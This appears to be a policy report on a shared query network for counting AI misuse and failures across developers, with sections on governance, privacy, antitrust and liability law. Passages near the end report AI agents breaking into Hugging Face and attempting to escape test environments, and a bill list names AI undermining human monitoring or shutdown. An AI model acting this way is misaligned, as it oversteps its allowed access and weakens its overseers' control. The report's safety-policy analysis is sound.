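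The data had been in separate places since 2001. Some of Kennedy's allies claimed that the CDC had scattered it to keep it from him, but a CDC spokesperson said that the way it was managed had not changed in the past year. Keeping the data in separate places made it harder for anyone to take all of it at once, but the health plans could not choose the health secretary or decide whom the department hired. Their strongest protection was to withdraw, which would have damaged the network for everyone else.

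A sponsor can also look for data elsewhere. KFF Health News' *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans’ Medical Records* reports that the department sought identifiable patient records from the state systems that hospitals use to exchange them. Some public health leaders objected and doubted that this was legal. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the department announced a plan for an updated vaccine monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects.

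An AI network would be easier to redirect to other purposes than a medical one because AI conversations cover almost every subject. A government that set up the network to count fake login pages could use the same software to count accounts that discussed a protest or an abortion. Even without names, the totals might show the government which developer to serve with a legal demand for the users' identities. Developers would therefore need to be able to refuse a new kind of question without leaving the network.

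However, the Datalink's history also shows the risk of letting only insiders ask questions. Kennedy and the Geiers cited the restrictions on access as evidence of a cover-up. There was a good reason for the restrictions, but outsiders who could not run their own analyses had to trust the people who could. Once an independent panel had approved the questions, a network could run outsiders' programs for them, as Dailymotion did. The researchers would then have no files to merge or remove.

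### Five possible hosts

The Frontier Model Forum is the easiest place to start because its six members already exchange threat information. *AI Integrity* says the Forum's agreement shows that companies recognise the need to coordinate, but objects that it lacks government participation and the legal protection needed to share sensitive commercial information. The Forum is also an industry body, so outsiders would have little reason to trust its figures on its own members' failures.

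*AI Integrity* proposes a government-run AI information-sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), led by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Government agencies would give companies profiles of attackers and warnings about current operations, and companies would provide incident reports and early signs of coordinated campaigns. The members would include xAI, which does not belong to the Forum.

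The White House called for a version of this centre in 2025. In February 2026 a senior official at CISA, part of DHS, said it was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be ready, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre does not appear to have opened since.

Other US plans overlap with the AI-ISAC. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group announced in July through which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software weaknesses. In August, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covered a proposal to designate the AI industry as critical infrastructure, with CISA as its lead agency. But by November the White House had left CISA out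 of its public discussions of a new AI task force, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with essential services without CISA. A developer deciding whether to join an AI-ISAC would reasonably want to know which part of the government would be running it in two years.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes another possible host, an AI threat fusion centre. Its main example is from June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models over a security concern that the company disputed. Access returned at the end of the month. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which the two sides invented the rules as they went along because they had no shared facts. Companies and officials already have ways to share information about cyberattacks, but Hersman sees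 no equivalent for biological threats, where much of the relevant intelligence is secret. A fusion centre could help fill that gap, but it would be less suitable for counting ordinary fraud, and users might object to an intelligence-focused body choosing which questions to ask about their conversations.

Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by NVIDIA, announced plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August 2026. SAFE would focus on failures, taking confidential reports of incidents and near misses and turning them into tests and guidance that others could use. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Muncaster (2026) quotes its backers' complaint that companies investigate AI incidents internally and keep the lessons to themselves. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, told Muncaster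 that the near misses would be the most valuable, because an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails never makes the news.

SAFE's draft principles would prevent any single vendor from controlling the findings, and the exchange would cover both open and proprietary models. It could be a good source of questions for a query network. But it would collect reports without data on total usage, so it could not measure how common misuse is. Its rules were also unfinished in August, when its announcement invited others to help write them.

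A regulator could run the network itself or, like the FDA, pay someone else to. If the law allowed it, the regulator could require every large developer to answer queries, so the worst performers couldn't stay out. The EU's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services already receive reports of serious AI incidents, but neither appears to run queries on developers' logs.

| Host | Independence | Membership | Legal powers | Speed | Status in late 2026 |
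|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Low, because it is an industry body | Six large companies | None over its members | Could start a trial soonest | Operating, but shares no routine counts |
| AI-ISAC | Independent of developers but close to government | Developers, data centre operators and agencies, in *AI Integrity*'s version | Voluntary sharing | Suited to urgent warnings | Under discussion in February, with no sign of a launch since |
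| AI threat fusion centre | Close to government | Government and frontier developers | Would depend on how the government set it up | Suited to urgent threats | Proposal |
| SAFE | No single vendor in control, according to the draft | Open to makers of all kinds of AI systems | None | Suited to lessons after an incident | Draft principles |
| Regulator | Independent of developers but exposed to political change | Every company the law covers | Could compel answers | Slow to set up | No known query network |

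None of these hosts is a good choice to do everything. Sentinel's arrangement, in which the sponsor pays a separate non-profit to coordinate the queries, is more promising. The Forum could sponsor a trial on distillation or fake login pages, where its members mostly want the same thing. Counts of the models' own failures would need a sponsor that developers do not control.

Separating the sponsor from the operator also gives the network a chance of surviving if the sponsor loses interest. CIS's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) concerns an American centre for sharing information about cyber threats that kept operating after it lost federal funding. Liability is also unsettled. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, DHS's new forum for discussing threats to essential services, ANCHOR-CI, lacks the protections that its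 predecessor gave participants.

### Rules for questions and refusals

The network's founding agreement should list the behaviours the network may count, such as fraud, distillation and dangerous medical advice. Counting anything else would need the consent of each developer that ran the query. The agreement should forbid questions about political opinions, religion or a named person, whoever the sponsor is, and questions designed to reveal a competitor's sales. A panel could decide doubtful cases. Its members would include privacy experts and representatives of users, much as Sentinel's privacy panel includes patients.

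New kinds of count would need review before anyone ran them. Sentinel posts draft plans for its repeated monitoring and most detailed studies online for two weeks of public comment. In an AI network, the same wait would use up nearly half of a 30-day retention period. It would be better to consult the public on broad categories in advance and let the panel approve individual queries within a day or two.

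A developer should be able to refuse any query but should have to give the panel a reason, and the network should publish how many queries each company refuses. Refusals matter more here than in Sentinel because the network has so few partners. If all four developers answered the bank query, chance would produce the rise from 80 to 112 accounts about once in 2,500 weeks. If A and B refused, the centre would see a rise from 19 to 30, which chance would produce about once in 85 weeks.

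### Logging and publication

The coordinating centre should log every query, including who asked for it, the stated purpose, the exact program, which developers ran it and what happened afterwards. An outside auditor could then check the program against the approved question. Each developer should keep its own copy of the log so that the centre cannot quietly change an entry. A public version should appear on a fixed schedule, but it could leave out detection thresholds and current investigations because those details would help criminals.

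Sentinel publishes completed studies once the FDA has accepted the final report, but the FDA can delay publication if it thinks a delay is in the public interest. An AI network should limit such delays to perhaps 90 days, with an extension only if the panel agrees that a criminal investigation requires it. It should also publish the queries that found nothing. Otherwise people would see only the alarming results, and a sponsor could withhold results that contradicted its policy.

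Developers should receive a result a day or so before publication so that they can point out errors, but they should not be able to block it. Sentinel typically tells its partners about a related safety announcement 24 hours or less in advance. It also bars participants from trading on unpublished results. AI developers would need the same rule, since a sudden rise in a competitor's failures could affect share prices.

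### Users and small developers

Sentinel has little need for an appeals process, because its summary counts do not affect any patient's care. In an AI network, a count could lead a developer to read a customer's conversations and close the account. Sentinel's policies do not require partners to act on a query's result alone. An AI network should go further and forbid developers to ban anyone because of a count or another company's suspicion. Each developer would have to find evidence in its own records, tell the user if a network query prompted the review, and offer an appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. The developer might need to delay the notice during a police investigation, but not indefinitely.

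Small developers should be able to join on similar terms to large ones, because attackers may move to services with fewer investigators. The cost of converting records could keep small developers out. Raebel described the burden on Kaiser as modest, but Kaiser had already spent nearly two decades maintaining a shared research format, and Raebel thought other partners probably found the work harder. The network could pay small developers' conversion costs, provide free software and accept fewer fields at first.

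Applicants would still have to pass a security check, since a fraud ring could set up a small AI company to learn which behaviours the network counted. They should also complete a test query on artificial records before their counts are added to the totals. Once admitted, every developer, large or small, should have one vote on the rules. If votes were weighted by number of users, A, which has half the accounts in the bank query, could block any question it disliked.

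## Privacy, competition and liability law

Before a developer answers a query, its lawyers will want to know whether answering is legal. Sentinel's data partners could be fairly sure it was, because Congress had ordered the system and health privacy rules already allowed it, but AI developers have much less to rely on.

### The legal basis that Sentinel had

Sentinel could rely on both the 2007 statute that ordered the system and HIPAA, the main US health privacy law. HIPAA lets insurers and hospitals disclose patient records to public health authorities without asking each patient. The Sentinel Initiative explains that its coordinating centre and partners also count as public health authorities because they work under contract for the FDA. HIPAA would let partners disclose patients' names for this purpose, but Sentinel's own rules are stricter.

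The FDA also classed Sentinel's work as public health practice instead of research, and the federal office that oversees research on people decided that its rules did not apply. Partners therefore don't need ethics board approval, which took a median of 23 days in DARWIN EU. Each partner still has to check its own state's privacy laws, and a federally assisted addiction clinic needs a patient's permission before sharing records that reveal the treatment.

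No statute requires any agency to build a similar network for AI logs. HIPAA doesn't apply to most conversations with consumer chatbots, so developers rarely need its public health exception. Other laws do protect those conversations, and the exception would not override them. The research rules are a smaller obstacle because they mainly cover federally funded studies and institutions that have agreed to follow them. They usually wouldn't apply to a company counting its own records, but they might apply to a university that ran the coordinating centre.

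### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what companies that carry or store other people's electronic messages may disclose. It does not stop a company from running a program on its own systems, so the legal risk begins when information leaves those systems.

The act protects the content of messages more strictly than account data, such as a customer's name, email address and payment details. A company that serves the public generally cannot give content to anyone. It can give account data to another private company, but not to a government agency unless an exception applies. Content includes any information about a message's "substance, purport, or meaning". If developer A told developer B that a particular customer had asked for a fake bank login page, A would therefore be disclosing content even if it sent none of the prompt's text. A fingerprint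 of the prompt might count as content for the same reason.

Several exceptions could allow disclosure. A company may disclose content with the user's consent, and OpenAI could argue that users of its consumer products consented to the "industry peers" clause in its privacy policy. A company may also disclose what it must to protect its own rights or property. That exception fits distillation much better than bank fraud, because distillation harms the developer itself, while bank fraud harms someone else's customers. Another exception allows disclosure to a government agency in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

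It is unclear whether the Stored Communications Act covers AI chats. Congress wrote it for services that pass messages between people or store and process data for customers. A chatbot user is writing to the developer's own system, so the developer might count as the recipient, and a recipient can disclose a message. The act also protects stored data only if the company has no right to use the content for anything except storage and processing, and many developers train their models on consumer chats. In 2024 a California appeals court held in *Snap v. Superior Court* that the act did not protect content that Snap and Meta could use for their own business purposes, but the state's supreme court agreed to review the decision.

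A cautious developer would probably assume that the act applies, because mistakes could be expensive. A user who wins a claim can receive at least $1,000, although some courts require proof of an actual loss. If A wrongly disclosed information about each of the 404,000 accounts in the last week of the bank query, the minimum damages would total $404 million.

Returning only totals avoids most of this risk, since no one can learn anything about a particular customer's messages from the figure 112. The risk remains when someone can narrow a total down to one customer, as with the pair of queries that exposed a single hospital.

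The Stored Communications Act also affects the choice of host for a coordinating centre. Sentinel's partners gained legal protection by working for a government agency, but under the act the same arrangement could make sharing harder, because a court might treat a centre that works for an agency as part of the government. Developers could therefore send account data more easily to a centre run by the Frontier Model Forum than to one run by the Department of Homeland Security.

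### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a company processes personal data, even if the data never leaves its computers. To run the bank query, a developer has to classify customers' messages and label their accounts. It needs a legal basis for that work, even though the total it returns is normally anonymous and therefore outside the regulation.

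The most suitable legal basis is probably "legitimate interests", which requires the developer to have a genuine purpose, to need the data for it, and to show that users' interests do not outweigh it. The regulation's introductory text gives fraud prevention as an example of a legitimate interest, and the regulation allows companies to reuse data for statistics if they have suitable safeguards. Developers have a good case for the bank query on both grounds. A has a weaker case for sending three competitors a list of suspected fraudsters, because someone could lose their account over a wrong match.

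A legitimate interest is not enough to justify processing some kinds of data. Labelling users as suicidal creates health data, which a company can process only on special grounds, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A query about dangerous replies to suicidal users would therefore be harder to justify in Europe than one about fake login pages, even though it is less likely to lead to someone losing an account.

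Only an official authority may control the processing of data about criminal offences, unless EU or national law authorises someone else and provides safeguards. Countries differ on whether this rule covers a company's suspicions. In the Netherlands it can, and a business that wants to share a blacklist of suspected offenders may need a licence from the data protection authority. Opposition to Dutch banks' joint monitoring suggests that AI developers could not count on getting a licence easily.

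Replacing names with codes may take data outside the GDPR for some recipients. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that whether coded data counts as personal data for a recipient depends on whether the recipient has realistic means of identifying the people. This helps a coordinating centre that receives random codes and cannot decode them. It does little for hashed email addresses that one developer sends to another, because the recipient can often decode them.

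The centre could have duties under the GDPR even if it receives only totals. The Court of Justice has held that organisations can be jointly responsible for processing without each having access to the data. A centre that decides what to count and writes the program helps determine why and how the developers process their logs. The members would need a written agreement about who informs users and handles their complaints. The most serious breaches can bring a fine of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

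### Promises to business customers

Contracts often restrict how developers use business customers' data more tightly than privacy law does. A typical contract lets the developer use a customer's prompts to provide the service, obey the law and enforce its usage policy, but not to improve its models. Counting attempts to make fake bank pages probably falls under enforcement. Measuring how often a model gives bad medical advice looks more like product research, especially if a competitor asked for the measurement.

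Sharing only totals helps a developer keep a promise of confidentiality, but computing them may still break a promise about how it will use the data. Some contracts allow aggregate statistics and others don't mention them. Under the GDPR, a developer that handles personal data for a business customer must follow that customer's instructions. If it runs a network query for its own purposes, it takes on full legal responsibility for that processing.

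The simplest solution is for developers to add a clause to new contracts permitting a published list of counts, and to leave out customers who refuse it. The network already needs to report how many accounts each developer excludes, so analysts could see how much this reduces coverage.

### Why competitors avoid exchanging usage data

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging information can help competitors reach or maintain such an agreement. Suppose developer A could see every week how many accounts used developer B's system to build web pages. A would soon know whether a price cut by B had won customers, and it could match the cut before losing many. If B expected that, it would have less reason to cut its price.

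Courts usually look at how concentrated the market is, how recent and detailed the data is, and whether competitors can identify each other's figures. The US antitrust agencies once set limits for health care providers' surveys of prices and costs. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to combine data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter of it. The results also could not allow competitors to identify any provider's figures. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023, but it remains a useful test.

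The bank query would pass only the first part, because its data is a few days old, it has four members, and A accounts for about half the total. A court would probably see less danger in the query because it measures misuse instead of prices. The denominators are the most sensitive part, so the centre could publish only the combined rate. Secure aggregation would also hide each company's figures from the centre.

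European courts have made a similar distinction. In 1998 the Court of Justice upheld a ban on an exchange that let competing tractor suppliers in the UK see each other's recent sales in detail. In 2006 it took a more favourable view of a Spanish register of borrowers' credit histories, provided that the market was not highly concentrated, the register did not reveal the lenders' identities and all lenders could use it on equal terms. An AI network would have trouble meeting the condition on concentration but could meet the other two.

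Acting on the results could be a bigger problem for the companies than the exchange itself. If four developers agreed to ban everyone on a shared list, a banned customer could accuse them of a boycott. This is another reason for each company to decide separately whom to ban.

### The 2026 antitrust bill

Two members of each chamber of Congress, one from each party, introduced a bill in July 2026 to make some of this cooperation safer. According to the text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, companies would not violate antitrust law by exchanging information about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". It lists six such risks:

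1. China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, steals, distils, weaponises or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure with serious consequences for security or public health.
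4. AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that could lead to any of the above or that benefits one of the four countries.

The companies would have to act in good faith, and any other purpose could be only an "insubstantial part" of their reason for acting. A company that receives information would need internal controls on using it for other purposes. The bill would not permit price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. It does not mention usage figures, so denominators could qualify if the companies needed them to measure a covered risk.

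The protection is an affirmative defence, so a company could still be sued and would have to prove that it met the conditions by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it more likely than not met them. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop the cooperation if the companies failed to prove their case, or if their actions were likely to increase AI security risks overall.

Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before agreeing to delay or limit the release, development or use of AI, but not before exchanging information. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, describes the requirement more broadly, as notice before "any coordinated action". Under the bill's text, sharing a weekly count would not require notice, but an agreement to block the same customers might, because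 it would limit their use of AI.

Ordinary fraud is not on the list. A lawyer could try to argue that software for stealing bank passwords is an offensive cyber weapon, a term the bill does not define, but the argument would be weak for a single fake login page. Influence operations could qualify only if one of the four governments was behind them and they posed a significant threat to national security. The Chinese law enforcement user's campaign against Sanae Takaichi might meet the first condition, but the second would be hard to show because the campaign targeted a Japanese politician and had almost no audience.

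Even for distillation, the bill's protection may depend on who is responsible. MiniMax and Moonshot AI are companies, so developers might have to show that China directed their distillation or benefited from it. Distillation by an American competitor would usually fall outside the bill. Developers in a network would often not know who was responsible when they began counting. But the bill protects efforts to identify and investigate a covered risk, so a good-faith search for foreign distillation should qualify even if the company responsible turned out to be American.

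### Arguments about the bill and its progress

Supporters say that legal uncertainty is already preventing useful cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, that its members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. Meserole also testified that foreign models used to be 12 to 18 months behind American ones and that distillation had helped reduce the gap to between four and six months.

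The article is by people who helped develop the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. Its claim that US companies are not working together against distillation is too strong, since Anthropic has shared indicators with other developers. But Meserole's account is credible evidence that lawyers limit what the companies discuss, and large companies can pay for legal advice more easily than small ones. Google supports the bill. So does Health-ISAC, which shares threat information in the health sector, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The announcement also mentions cooperation through the Frontier Model Forum.

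Critics worry that companies could use safety as an excuse to restrict competition. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about AI companies agreeing to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another argued that outdated rules would be harder for Congress to correct than for an agency. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

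These objections mainly concern coordinated slowdowns, which the bill would also protect. They are much weaker when applied to sharing a weekly count of distillation attempts. Congress could pass only the part of the bill on exchanging information.

Guidance from the antitrust agencies would be quicker. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. They have issued nothing similar for AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) criticizes the agencies for withdrawing their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 without replacing them. According to ProMarket, the agencies began asking for comments on new guidelines in February 2026. The Mercatus Center asked them to include guidance on information sharing that uses privacy-enhancing technologies, a category that could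 include a query network.

Just Security objects that guidance would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. It also says that asking the agencies to review a plan in advance can take months, which is too slow for urgent research. The delay matters less for a query network, whose members could submit the founding agreement and the first few queries before they started. After one such review, in 2000, the Justice Department told an electricity industry research body that it did not intend to challenge a programme for exchanging cybersecurity information.

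An earlier House version of the bill, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have required companies to notify the FTC as well and let the FTC seek court orders. The July bill gives the FTC neither role. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The bill has made little visible progress. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026) shows the House version going to the Judiciary Committee, and AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) dates the separate Senate bill, S. 5105, to 23 July. Neither appears to have become law by 5 December 2026.

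### The 2015 cybersecurity law

Congress modelled the bill on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That act has already lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), and a temporary measure extends it only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Business groups want a ten-year renewal in the defence bill, but *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a standoff of more than a year. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists on adding a provision about speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

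The 2015 Act allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" despite any other law, including the Stored Communications Act, and protects them from lawsuits over the sharing. In return, it requires them to remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. The 2026 bill, by contrast, would change only antitrust law.

An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat to a computer system or the data on it. It might describe a way to get past a security control or to trick someone into doing so. A prompt that produced a working phishing page could be an indicator, as could the email address of an account that sent the messages. A prompt for translating a romance scam probably could not, because the scammer persuades the victim to send money without attacking a computer system.

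The act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. This makes it unclear whether the act covers distillation, since a company that asks a chatbot millions of ordinary questions may not have broken into anything. The case for calling distillation an attack is stronger when the company uses fake identities or tries to avoid blocks. Just Security says the 2015 act does not cover current AI risks, which seems right for biological weapons but too sweeping for phishing and malicious software.

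| Kind of misuse or failure | 2026 bill | 2015 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation for the Chinese government | Yes | Uncertain |
| Help with biological weapons | Yes | Probably not |
| Malicious software | If it counts as an offensive cyber weapon | Usually |
| Fake bank login pages | Probably not | Probably, for details of a particular attack |
| Romance scams | No | Probably not |
| State influence operations | Only if the threat to national security is significant | Probably not |
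| Dangerous replies to suicidal users | No | No |

A weekly total does not fit the 2015 Act well, because a count of 112 accounts does not describe any particular attack. The poor fit matters mainly for antitrust, since totals carry much less privacy risk than prompts. The Act would be more useful later, once A had investigated its accounts and wanted to send B the details of a phishing campaign. Members should not make the network depend on the Act while Congress keeps extending it by a few months at a time.

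### When a count becomes evidence

Privacy and antitrust law determine whether developers may share a count, but liability law gives them a reason not to run the query that produces it. To win a negligence case, an injured person usually has to show that the company should have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care, and the query's result can help prove both.

In the invented figures, B's chatbot gave suicidal users dangerous replies more often than A's did. If a user of B's chatbot later died and the family sued, their lawyers could use the count to show that B knew about the problem, and A's lower rate to argue that a safer system was possible. If B had done nothing for a year, the family might also seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish especially bad conduct.

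The count could help A defend itself, particularly if a later query showed that its rate had fallen after a fix. US federal courts generally don't allow a plaintiff to use a fix as proof of earlier negligence, but this rule often doesn't exclude evidence of the investigation that led to the fix. A company that never counted might still lose a lawsuit, because a court could decide that it should have known about the problem. The legal risk is therefore greatest for a developer that measures a problem and then doesn't act on it.

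A developer that joined a network to avoid pooling its logs could still lose control of them in a lawsuit. Lawyers could request the network's results from each developer or from the coordinating centre, and could ask a court to stop deletion. In 2025 a court handling copyright cases against OpenAI ordered it to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted several months. Later that year the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million deidentified conversations.

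Two government actions in 2026 make this concern more immediate. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A network's query results would be obvious documents to request in such an investigation. If a company advertised its chatbot as safe while its own counts showed a serious problem, the FTC could argue that the advertising was deceptive.

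California's case against OpenAI depends more directly on what the company should have expected. The state sued on 16 November over the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If a network had already counted attempts by agents at several companies to leave their test environments, California could cite a high count as a warning that OpenAI ignored, while OpenAI could cite a low one as a reason it did not expect the attack.

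### Protection for safety reports

Medicine and aviation have tried to keep fear of lawsuits and penalties from discouraging safety reports. Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send analyses of mistakes to approved patient safety organisations. Courts generally cannot order hospitals to disclose those analyses or admit them as evidence. The patient's original medical record has no such protection, so a hospital cannot hide it by sending a copy to a patient safety organisation.

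Drug companies, which must report suspected side effects to the FDA, have a weaker form of protection. Under federal law, such a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, but lawyers can still obtain it.

Aviation relies more on limits on punishment. Pilots and other staff can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot use the reports to penalise staff, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. Airlines also share flight data through ASIAS, a programme MITRE runs for the FAA, under an agreement that the data is for safety, not enforcement.

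These protections have not always held up in private lawsuits. After a plane crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal court in Florida gave some protection to pilots' voluntary reports to their airline. Another federal court refused to protect similar reports after a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky. Airlines could therefore rely on the FAA's promise more than on protection from the courts.

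AI developers have no general equivalent. The 2015 Act limits how government agencies can use threat indicators to regulate the companies that share them, but it would not cover a count of dangerous replies. The network's members could agree by contract to keep the results confidential, but a court could still order them to disclose the results. Companies could also have their lawyers direct each query, then claim that the results were confidential legal advice. That claim would be weak for a routine weekly count, and weaker once the company had sent the count to others.

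Congress could protect query results as it protects hospitals' analyses, while leaving the conversations themselves available to an injured user's lawyers. This would make companies more willing to count their models' failures, which they have the strongest reason not to count. However, an injured person could then prove what the chatbot said to them but not that the company knew it was saying the same thing to thousands of others. As a compromise, Congress could protect a result for a limited time, perhaps six months, and remove the protection if the developer did not investigate. Published totals would remain public, and regulators could still use them to decide which companies to examine.
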